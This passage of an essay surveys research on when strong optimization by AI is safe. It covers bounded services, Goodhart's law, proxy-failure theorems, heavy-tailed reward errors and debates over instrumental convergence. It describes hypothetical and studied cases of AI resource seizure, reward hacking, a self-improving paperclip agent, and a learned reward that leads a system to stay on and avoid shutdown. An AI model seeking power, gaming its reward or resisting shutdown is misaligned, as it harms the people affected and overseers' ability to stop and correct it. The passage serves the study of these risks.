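Drexler leaves open how many tasks are like translation. He contrasts translation with giving the same broad understanding to autonomous corporations that maximize profit without constraint, which he thinks could create enormous risks.

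### Domains with no unsafe options

If developers could prove that every option in a domain was harmless, a badly chosen objective could waste their time but not hurt anyone. *When can optimization be done safely* treats such a proof as the strongest form of a more general requirement that people understand the search process, the measure and the domain well enough to be justifiably confident in the result. Finding a line of best fit meets this requirement. The essay suggests that a statistician could probably even let the public submit candidate lines, because only one honest person would need to submit the best one.

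Recurrent neural networks, which feed earlier results back into later steps, don't meet the condition that every option in the domain is safe. With suitable settings they can implement arbitrary programs, so the domain contains harmful programs as well as useful ones. Developers can't count on sorting them automatically, because no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever take a particular action. They may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe, but they would have to do this for whichever program the search picked, instead of proving once that any choice is safe.

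A companion essay, *Safety data sheets for optimization processes*, recommends limiting programs that nobody understands to as small a part of a system as possible. A robot may need a neural network to build a 3D model of a room from camera footage, but an ordinary program might then plan a path through the model. People can compare the model with the real room and verify the planning program mathematically. Verification also forces them to list the assumptions under which the program works.

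Those assumptions have to include how people use the output. A fitted line isn't dangerous if it is only drawn on a chart, but if a hospital uses it to set the dose on a drug pump, some lines could kill a patient, and the proof would have to rule those out.

*Domain-limited optimization*, from the research group Dovetail, proposes the more ambitious hypothesis that developers can build very powerful optimizers safely if each one optimizes only certain aspects of the world. The group hopes to use systems theory to define such limits properly. For now this is a research program, and nobody has a general method for building optimizers that are limited in this way.

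### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has provided the strongest recent cases of hard optimization in a closed domain. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

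A proof checker either accepts a text or rejects it, and nothing that happens in the world afterwards can improve the verdict. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers had accepted every step. The checkers worked on an inert copy, which kept them out of reach of any malicious code in the original. (Some people had worried that an AI might exploit a bug in a checker instead of finding a real proof, but Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls that concern theoretical so far.)

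Mathematicians could therefore accept the proof before anyone fully understood it, but it would be reckless to accept a 250,000-page plan for running a power grid that way.

Existing computers were enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though Minsky had imagined a machine turning the planet into computers to find the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Alpöge's timeline, which places the key advances between October 6 and November 16.

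OpenAI's work that fall was closer to Minsky's story in that the model had less human guidance. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, whose article Torres summarizes, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's results, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on October 6, and Häggström, in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), recalls ranking that day as perhaps the most dramatic in the history of mathematics. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code. The rest depend more on human judgment. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that the company had found a sign error, which proof checkers are good at catching.

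Both cases show that a very strong search can solve hard problems without seizing resources. They are weaker evidence against Minsky's argument, which is about a machine that can get more computers for itself. Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing the work took, as Grey Enlightenment notes in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). But people presumably decided how much the models could use, and if so, the models never had the option of taking over the world's computers. Drexler could reasonably count that as a success for resource limits, and someone who agrees with Minsky could accept the same facts.

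According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported solutions or progress on 372. The unsolved problems are more informative here, because a machine that is stuck might benefit from more computers, while one that has found a proof has little further use for them. On most of the other 3,600 or so, the model presumably used up its allotment or gave up. A bounded search should end that way, but these results don't show what the model would have done if it could have obtained more computers.

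Success in a closed domain may also improve capabilities outside it. Mowshowitz quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at building AI. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that progress will be fast but considers it lucky that superhuman research came before broad autonomy in the real world. They disagree about how much danger to expect as developers apply similar systems to other tasks, though neither is worried about the proof itself.

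### Answers that contain plans

The answer to a practical question, unlike a proof, might include instructions for someone to follow. The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a hypothetical language model with no goals of its own, no memory between questions and only about ten seconds of thought per answer. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The owner then asks for a better way, and the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all of the code.

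In the story, the owner reads the program and decides not to run it. If somebody ran it, it might crash or place a lot of online orders. But one of the calls to the model might also detect that the effort is badly coordinated and produce code to improve it. In the essay's scenario, this continues until a mass of programs is rewriting itself and optimizing hard for paperclips. The model's developers trained it to give good answers, not to seek this outcome, but a self-improving agent happens to be a very good answer to the question.

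Drexler's translator and the imagined model both turn text into text, so that format can't be what makes translation safe. The best translation of a sentence is just another sentence, but the best answer to a question about how to get something done may be a plan much broader in scope than the question.

Drexler could reply that the owner's question wasn't really bounded. It had a deadline, but "lots" is open-ended, and the owner didn't penalize effort or side effects. If the owner had asked for a thousand paperclips for under $20 without bothering anyone, it would have been hard to find a better plan than the online order. Drexler also recommends using several different systems to propose answers and criticize them, and a critic looking for risks might well flag the program.

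That reply works less well for another of the essay's examples, in which the people running a paperclip factory want only advice. The model helps them invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which makes an excellent factory but could also kill everyone if someone gave it the wrong instructions. The danger comes from what the people now know how to build, so it exists even though the model never acts and nobody has to run a program without reading it.

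*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story and reports no experiment, and a lot would have to go right for its short program to become a self-improving swarm. One commenter complained that the essay presents an intuition as an argument and wrongly treats agency as independent of optimization power. But the first step of the story is now ordinary. Coding agents such as Codex are language models connected to software that runs the code they write, and users often let them work without reading every line.

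### What buyers want

Drexler's case for a future built from bounded services also depends on what people will pay for. He argued that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that economic and military competition doesn't by itself require agents with open-ended goals. Critics reply that some buyers want such agents. Someone who wants to get rich, for example, would pay for an agent that makes money any way it can, with little supervision. Bounded services would be a poor substitute, because working out what to do is a large part of making money. Drexler acknowledged that people might well build agents with open-ended goals.

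The personal agents on sale in late 2026 are a partial test of this view. On December 2, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026), they can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through any accounts the customer connects. Meta sells a rival called Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

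These products show that many people want agents that work in an open domain. An agent with access to someone's email and credit card can affect far more than a translation program can. There is less evidence that customers want open-ended objectives, since renewing a passport or finding a cheap flight is a bounded task. Drexler's services always included agents with stable, bounded abilities, so he could see many of these uses as consistent with his model. But a customer can ask a general-purpose agent to make as much money as possible just as easily as to book a flight. Unless the developer builds in limits, whether a task is bounded depends on what each customer asks for.

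## The view that the danger lies in an imperfect measure

A customer who tells an agent to make as much money as possible has given it an open-ended objective that leaves out everything else the customer cares about, such as staying out of prison. Some researchers think the danger comes from this omission rather than from the open-endedness. On their view, the danger depends on how the measure errs among the options that strong optimization would select. Even a modest objective can be dangerous if a terrible option scores highest on it. Maximizing an ambitious objective would be safe if it measured exactly what people want.

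Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) write in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that better optimization surely produces more value if the stated objective completely represents a person's goals. Minsky's Riemann machine is consistent with this claim because its objective left out the mathematicians' concern for the planet. The view therefore treats harmful resource gathering as another result of measuring the wrong thing.

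"Safe" here means safe for the people whose wishes the objective measures. Optimizing an exact measure of a factory owner's wishes could still be very bad for the neighbors.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is about measures that fail under pressure. It comes from a remark about monetary policy that the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975. Marilyn Strathern popularized the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

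David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four types of Goodhart's law, which exam scores can illustrate. Regressional Goodhart occurs because choosing the highest scores also selects for luck, so the top student probably knows a little less than the score suggests. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Students who score higher usually know more, but one with a perfect score may have memorized every past paper. Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody raises the measure without affecting the goal, for example by marking more generously. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with aims of their own, such as a tutoring company that obtains leaked papers.

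Goodhart's law is a warning, but many measures remain useful when they become targets. Several groups have therefore tried to work out mathematically when a proxy fails.

### Attributes that the measure leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but each one uses up limited resources and has a lowest possible level. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest level there. If a missing attribute were higher, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute and using the freed resources to increase one in its objective.

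Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. As the system optimizes, the true value rises, levels off and then falls.

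The following numbers are invented, but they use the same constraint and assume that no attribute can go below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. Past the halfway point, each gain in the proxy removes more value, through lost diversity and well-being, than it adds.

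Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be as large as you like if a missing attribute can fall far enough. This result requires a condition called compactness, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than any given level of value.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It excludes every scale of value that has a worst point, although a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Compactness can also hold when the proxy does no harm. Suppose we value happiness x plus beauty y, neither can go below 0, and we can achieve any combination with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends up with no beauty and about 4.25 units of happiness. Compactness holds wherever the optimizer starts, but the total falls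 from 6 to 4.25 if it starts from 3 of each and rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts from 2 of each.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state keeps some attribute the proxy omits above its lowest level. Maximizing the proxy then never reaches a best state, though it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its lowest level today and every feasible state that minimizes it is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The happiness example meets this second condition if it starts at 3 and 3, but not if it starts at 2 and 2.

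Actual Balance seems plausible for many real objectives. Few people would accept the lowest possible air quality in exchange for any amount of ad revenue. But Neth notes that these results describe only where optimization ends up, not how soon it gets there.

The assumption about resources is more doubtful. A commenter on the essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that the model rules out attributes that help each other, which are common in the real world. If users abandon a miserable community, the recommender can't earn its revenue without preserving some well-being. However, this protects only the things an optimizer needs, and a very capable system might need few of the things people care about.

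Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to have the robot hold every attribute missing from its objective constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. But designers who can't list those attributes will struggle to keep them all fixed. The second is for people to keep changing the objective, so that the robot always trades an attribute that currently matters little for one that matters a lot. In their model this leads to the best state. Neth replies that people would have to measure every attribute to do this, and if they could, they wouldn't need a proxy.

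Neth suggests that we stop optimizing when things get worse and then look for a better proxy. People would need to know only whether life is improving, but even that can be hard to tell if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes. The system also has to let people stop it.

### The wrong exchange rate

An objective can include every attribute people care about and still weight those attributes wrongly. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose objective includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The system can buy expensive ingredients and serve fewer, better meals, or buy cheap ones and serve more.

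The relevant states are the Pareto-optimal ones, in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that, for each of these states, some proxy that rewards both attributes ranks it highest. Optimizing such a proxy can therefore reduce the true value to a given level if and only if some Pareto-optimal state has a true value that low. In the restaurant example, one Pareto-optimal state has the most meals and completely dissatisfied customers.

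The damage from a wrong weight depends on the shape of the trade-off. Suppose the owner's true value is meals plus twice satisfaction, each on a scale from 0 to 10, while the proxy weights meals at 1.01 and satisfaction at 1. If the squares of the two can sum to at most 100, the proxy is highest at about 7.1 meals and 7.0 satisfaction, which gives the owner 21.2, or 5% below the maximum of 22.4. If instead the two themselves can sum to at most 10, the proxy is highest at 10 meals and no satisfaction, which gives the owner 10, half the maximum of 20.

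A proxy that includes every attribute rules out some bad outcomes, because the system will never waste ingredients that could have improved either attribute. Such a proxy can lead to the worst state only if that state is Pareto-optimal, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural.

### One error in the wrong place

Cross and colleagues also study proxies that are exactly right almost everywhere. In their smallest example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. If both trains turn, they crash.

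| Switches | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Although the system is right about three of the four settings, a perfect optimizer always chooses the crash. Weaker optimization does less harm. If all four settings are equally likely to begin with, a Boltzmann optimizer causes a crash 31% of the time at k = 1 and 70% at k = 10.

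This objective is very modest. It covers two switches for a few minutes, and the system gains no resources by causing a crash. If Drexler's bounded services were scored this way, their limits wouldn't prevent the accident, although his penalty for side effects might.

The railway example is one case of a general theorem about worlds with a finite number of states. If people regard no state as perfect, a single error is enough to make a proxy catastrophic, meaning that strong optimization of it always drives the true value to its lowest level. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so a proxy could be correct for more than 99.9999% of them and still lead to the worst one.

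People who are easier to please are safer. If they regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to misjudge all of those as well as a bad one, because an optimizer might otherwise settle on a perfect state. If a quarter of all states are perfect, the proxy must therefore be wrong about more than a quarter of them. (This version of the theorem assumes that people's values take at least three different levels.)

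Larger worlds are worse in this respect. Cross and colleagues represent a continuous world by numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. They suppose developers can guarantee that the proxy rarely differs from the true value by more than a small tolerance. However strict the guarantee, some catastrophic proxy satisfies it. One such proxy equals the true value except for a very thin spike at the worst state, which makes that state the proxy's highest point. Random tests will almost certainly miss a thin enough spike, but a strong optimizer will find it.

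These theorems prove that bad proxies exist, but as Cross and colleagues stress, they don't show that training is likely to produce one. A spike at exactly the worst point is an odd thing for a system to learn. Assuming that training favors simple functions doesn't settle the probability, because the estimate could be as high or as low as you like, depending on the language used to define simplicity. The results refute the idea that high accuracy on ordinary cases guarantees safety, but they don't establish how often an accurate proxy goes wrong.

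### Errors with heavy tails

Regressional Goodhart requires only random error, not a missing attribute or a planted spike. Suppose each option's proxy score U is its true value V plus an independent error X. Selecting for a high U then selects partly for V and partly for X, and the question is how much of each we get.

If V and X both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, an option with score u has this expected true value:

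E(V | U = u) = u · Var(V) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(X))

With equal variances, the fraction is one half by symmetry, so an option that scores 10 points above average has an expected true value 5 points above average. If the error's variance is nine times the true value's variance, the fraction is one tenth. But the fraction is the same for every score, so harder optimization always raises the expected true value.

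An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. The tail of a normal distribution falls faster, so fewer than 1% of results at least four standard deviations above average reach five. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that, under a normal distribution, a very high total of value and error most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly high error. If the error is heavy-tailed, the high total most likely comes from an enormous error on an option of ordinary value.

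The table compares two kinds of error when V is normal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The normal error has the same distribution as V. The heavy-tailed error is always at least 1 and exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³.

| Proxy score at least | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
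| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

In the right-hand column, mild selection helps and strong selection undoes the gain. As selection gets stronger, the average true value falls back towards 0, which is the average from choosing at random. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this happens when the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value does. It also proves that the average true value rises without limit when the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and the true value has no upper limit.

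Heavy tails also weaken the common safeguard of penalizing a language model for diverging from its original version during training. If a model's scores have the same 1/x³ tail, the chance of a score above 10,000 is one in a trillion. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds at least 10 points to the average score, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only about 0.02. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, the same change would require a divergence of about 50,000. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can therefore get a very high average score without becoming more useful, while acting almost exactly as it did before.

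Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, by analogy with "catastrophic forgetting" in neural networks. A commenter on the earlier essay objected that ending up where you started isn't very bad. The reply was that a random action by a superintelligent system might be a global catastrophe. That may be right, but it depends on what the system would do without optimization, which the theorem doesn't address.

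In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimizing the proxy too far is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Which law applies depends on the tail of the error's distribution.

The danger depends on how errors relate to the true value, as well as on how heavy the tails are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the normal case to errors that are correlated with the true value. The fraction becomes (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the true value, b is the variance of the error and c is the covariance between them. The paper assumes that a is larger than b. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, for example, it is −1/6, so an option that scores 12 has an expected true value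 of −2. This happens without a heavy tail, because the proxy tends to overrate bad options by more than they fall below average.

Even an error that averages zero at every level of true value can cause trouble. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error is normal for options of middling value and vanishes for very good and very bad ones. An excellent option then has to earn its high score by merit alone, while a middling one can get there by luck. Under strong selection nearly all the winners are middling, although the proxy is perfectly accurate about the best options. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the true value as 0. It works out to 1, the top of the middling range, but either way it stops growing.)

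*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. A proxy for complex human preferences leaves many things unconstrained, so the error can grow in many directions. Nobody can measure the tail of that error because nobody can write down the true goal. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimization. Not knowing the tail is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. The theorems behind the argument also cover only particular families of distributions.

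Some evidence points the other way. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, and most of their other tests also suggested light tails. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. A model that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, with a divergence of about 13. One reward model was small and the other medium-sized, and a stronger search might have found higher scores. Gao and colleagues did find in experiments that true reward eventually falls, and Kwa and colleagues suspect the cause is a relationship between error and true value.

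### Mistaking means for ends

Another kind of error could lead a system to gather resources even if it never reasons that they would be useful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who dislikes vegetables but chooses them over ice cream for her health. An AI assistant might conclude that she likes the taste and keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

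People choose according to both immediate rewards and what they expect to happen later, but common methods of learning rewards from human choices assume that only immediate rewards matter. The reward they learn for a state therefore mixes its true reward with its value, meaning the future reward it leads to.

Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states to prove that even a slight mixture can be disastrous. The agent usually waits a long time in a common state. It then loses 1 point passing through a stepping stone, gains M points at a goal and returns to the common state. If the wait averages 1,000 steps and M is 100, a full round takes about 1,002 steps and earns 99 points, or roughly 0.1 per step. The agent could also stay on the stepping stone and lose a point at every step, which is the worst possible policy.

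Suppose the learned reward gives the stepping stone 5 points instead of −1. The agent can collect 5 points per step by standing still there, while completing rounds earns only about 0.1, so it never goes on to the goal. Marklund and colleagues show that any fixed degree of mixing has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

They describe a similar case in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to pass a ladder to get a key. The learned reward for climbing the ladder was high, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The mistake matters this much only when the real goal is hard to revisit and a useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. The theorem covers only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work.

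They also apply the idea to shutdown. If people want a system to switch off but the learned reward gives it points for preparing to switch off, the system may stay on to keep earning points.

They don't discuss resources, but money and computing power look like natural examples of means to other ends. People usually want them for what they can do with them, but choose them so often that a learned reward might treat them as good in themselves. A system with that reward would accumulate them even without a further goal. Omohundro's chess robot would acquire hardware to win games, so it would have a reason to use it, whereas a system that valued resources for their own sake might just hoard them.

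### Errors that do no harm

Many proxies are wrong in ways that don't matter. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high in every room still shows which room is warmest. An error that leaves the ranking of options unchanged can't change which option a perfect optimizer picks. Errors low in the ranking are often harmless too. If the railway system had valued the crash at 0.3 instead of 0, it would still have sent both trains straight.

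A proxy has to rank gambles correctly as well as certain outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have true values of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.4 and 0. The order is right, but a coin flip between the best and the worst averages 0.5 on both scales, so the proxy ranks it above the middle outcome even though its true value is lower. A proxy avoids this problem if it differs from the true values only by an added constant or a positive multiplier. Rewarding a means isn't always a mistake, since researchers know ways to reward progress towards a goal without changing which policies are best.

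Some errors in the measure even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient, the main family of methods for training language models on rewards. In a simple version, training raises an answer's score inside the model at a rate equal to the answer's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Common answers therefore gain faster than rare ones with the same above-average reward.

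Suppose a model gives an excellent answer (reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre answer (reward 0.6) 39% of the time and a useless one (reward 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.244. Training pushes the model towards each answer by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That push is about 0.139 for the mediocre answer and 0.008 for the excellent one, so the model moves towards the mediocre answer about 18 times as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. If a faulty reward scored the mediocre answer at 0, the average would drop to 0.01 and only the excellent answer would get a positive push.

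This affects how developers should judge reward models. The standard test measures how often a reward model ranks answers correctly, so it weights every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues devised versions that weight mistakes by how much they would harm training. These usually predicted a trained model's performance better than the standard test did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

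Shang and colleagues also prove that errors about very improbable answers barely affect training. This is compatible with the finding that a single spike can ruin the outcome, because the two results concern different amounts of optimization. Cross and colleagues consider the limit of unlimited optimization, where the optimizer ends up in the highest-scoring state however unlikely that state was at first. The guarantee from Shang and colleagues holds for a fixed length of training, and the longer the training, the more improbable the misjudged answers have to be at the start. A much stronger optimizer could therefore still end up at a spike that has almost no effect in a short training run.

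## The view that an objective's form predicts little about power-seeking

Cross and colleagues proved that disastrous proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Several philosophers see a similar gap in the case for instrumental convergence. They accept that some goals would lead a capable system to seize resources, but deny that we can predict this from a goal's general form. On their view, we would also need to know the system's exact goal, its other options, and what it would lose by trying to gain power.

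### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Bostrom defines instrumental convergence as the claim that certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take and he might well fail.

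Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain means, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad has plenty of uses for money and hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that power-seeking AI will cause a catastrophe depends on the claim that AI would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, which doesn't follow from power being useful. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A country may seek power without destroying all its competitors,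 since it may also care at least a little about the people who live in them.

This is reassuring only if the system has other concerns too. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model drives every attribute missing from its objective to the lowest possible level, so if the objective omits people's welfare, the robot lacks the concern for others that keeps Thorstad from robbing banks. Even a modest concern for people might not restrain a system if power would bring enough of something else it values, a possibility Thorstad calls rapid swamping. He replies that a system's goals are likely to contain small errors, but that nobody has shown they are likely to contain errors this large.

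### Random desires

Gallow asks how a perfectly rational system would act if we knew nothing about its desires. His model gives every possible world, meaning a complete history of what might happen, a number for how well it satisfies those desires. The numbers are random. They have the same average for every world, they are as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and learning one of them reveals nothing about the rest. The system picks the act A with the highest expected score:

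Σ P_A(W) · D(W)

Here D(W) is the number assigned to world W, and P_A(W) is the probability of that world if the system does A. A world includes the act that led to it, so D can depend on how the system gets something as well as what it gets.

In a one-off choice between two acts, the system is equally likely to prefer either. Suppose one act seizes a power station and the other doesn't. For every set of desires that favors seizing it, reflecting the value it gives each outcome across the average produces an equally likely set that opposes seizing it. Adding more options can't raise any act's chance of being preferred above one half, because an act must beat every rival to be the best, and it has only an even chance of beating any one of them.

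Still, Gallow proves that if the desires follow a normal distribution, acts that leave less to chance are more likely to be best. Suppose one of three acts has a certain result and the other two each have four equally likely results. Averaging over four results tends to make an act's expected score less extreme. The score's spread is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 for the certain act and ½ for the others. The certain act then has a 40% chance of being best, against 30% for each of the others. It is also the most likely to be worst. In Gallow's illustration, the chances of being best are 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that no act's chance of being best can fall below 25% when there are three acts, or below 12.5% when there are four.

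Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. A plan to wipe out humanity might leave more to chance, because its results would depend on how people responded.

The bias can be much larger when one choice leads to others. Suppose there are ten prizes, and each day a system can take that day's prize or wait for the next. Only one of the ten plans takes the first prize, so the system waits on the first day with probability 9/10. This is the fork from Turner and colleagues' theorem with more branches. A similar effect favors keeping one's desires. If the system can choose between two prizes with its present desires, but would certainly pick the first after changing them, keeping them is best with probability 2/3, assuming that every world's number comes from the same distribution.

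However, keeping choices open can mean risking death. Gallow imagines a system that can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan stops immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette, so a system equally likely to adopt any plan will probably play. Gallow concludes that goal preservation is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list and that the case for survival, resources and technology depends on the details of each decision.

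Even goal preservation has critics. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that a system that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it holds, because it no longer holds that goal. This may show that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, but it doesn't seem to answer Omohundro's example of the chess robot, which evaluates a switch to checkers before making it, using its current goal.

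### Actions that improve later actions

A commenter on Gallow's online draft objected that none of his models includes anything like improving technology or gaining resources, which are useful because they make later actions more effective. The commenter proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which a system can edit over a million steps. Each edit normally changes one number by 0.01, but if the system first upgrades its technology, each edit changes one number by 0.1. A particular plan with the upgrade may be no more likely to beat a particular plan without it than to lose to it, but almost all the best plans could still begin with the upgrade.

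A smaller example shows what this depends on. A dial starts at zero, and a system has ten moves, each of which turns it one notch up or down. The system can instead use its first move to install a stronger motor, and each of the other nine moves then turns the dial ten notches up or down. The objective is to finish as close as possible to a whole-number target from −90 to 90. The motor gives a strictly better result for 140 of the 181 possible targets, because without it the dial can't get more than 10 notches from zero.

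Now suppose, as in Gallow's model, that every sequence of moves has its own independent random value. Of the 1,536 sequences, 512 begin by turning the dial up, 512 by turning it down and 512 by installing the motor. Installing the motor is then the best first move only a third of the time, as often as each of the other two.

The motor helps in the first case because nearby positions have similar values, which Gallow's model excludes. A system with independent random desires could rate a world with a thousand paperclips very highly and one with a thousand and one very low, whereas the goals people worry about, such as profit or paperclips, vary much more smoothly. His result is therefore a better objection to claims about all possible goals than a guide to the goals people are likely to give machines. Gallow replied to the commenter that an early upgrade creates two competing biases, since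 it may open up more plans, but those plans may also have less predictable results. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in the commenter's world.

### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions the more basic claim that acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal. The obvious meaning of "promotes" is "makes more likely", which requires a baseline for comparison. Suppose the baseline is doing nothing, and a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing. Then doing nothing can't count as promoting the goal, although it is the only thing that would work. Using what would happen without the action as the baseline also fails. If a letter to either the chair or the dean would guarantee the job, and the applicant would otherwise write to the dean, then writing to the chair doesn't count as promoting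 the goal.

Sharadin's solution is always to compare two specific actions. Doing one rather than the other promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none then promotes almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if those are the system's only options. In Sharadin's analogy, cooking and eating people rather than poison promotes almost any goal Brett might have, but this is a reason to fear Brett only if he has no other options. It would be more worrying if acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources promoted almost any goal, but it doesn't help with goals such as buying a stick of gum, for which one dollar is as good as a million.

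Some philosophers say instead that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, counting one more grain improves the match, but acquiring more money doesn't. This account makes it too easy to conclude that acquiring resources doesn't promote a goal. Buying flour is an ordinary step towards baking a cake, even though it doesn't make the world much more like one with a finished cake. Sharadin acknowledges that supporters of this account typically combine it with one based on probability, which brings back the comparison between actions.

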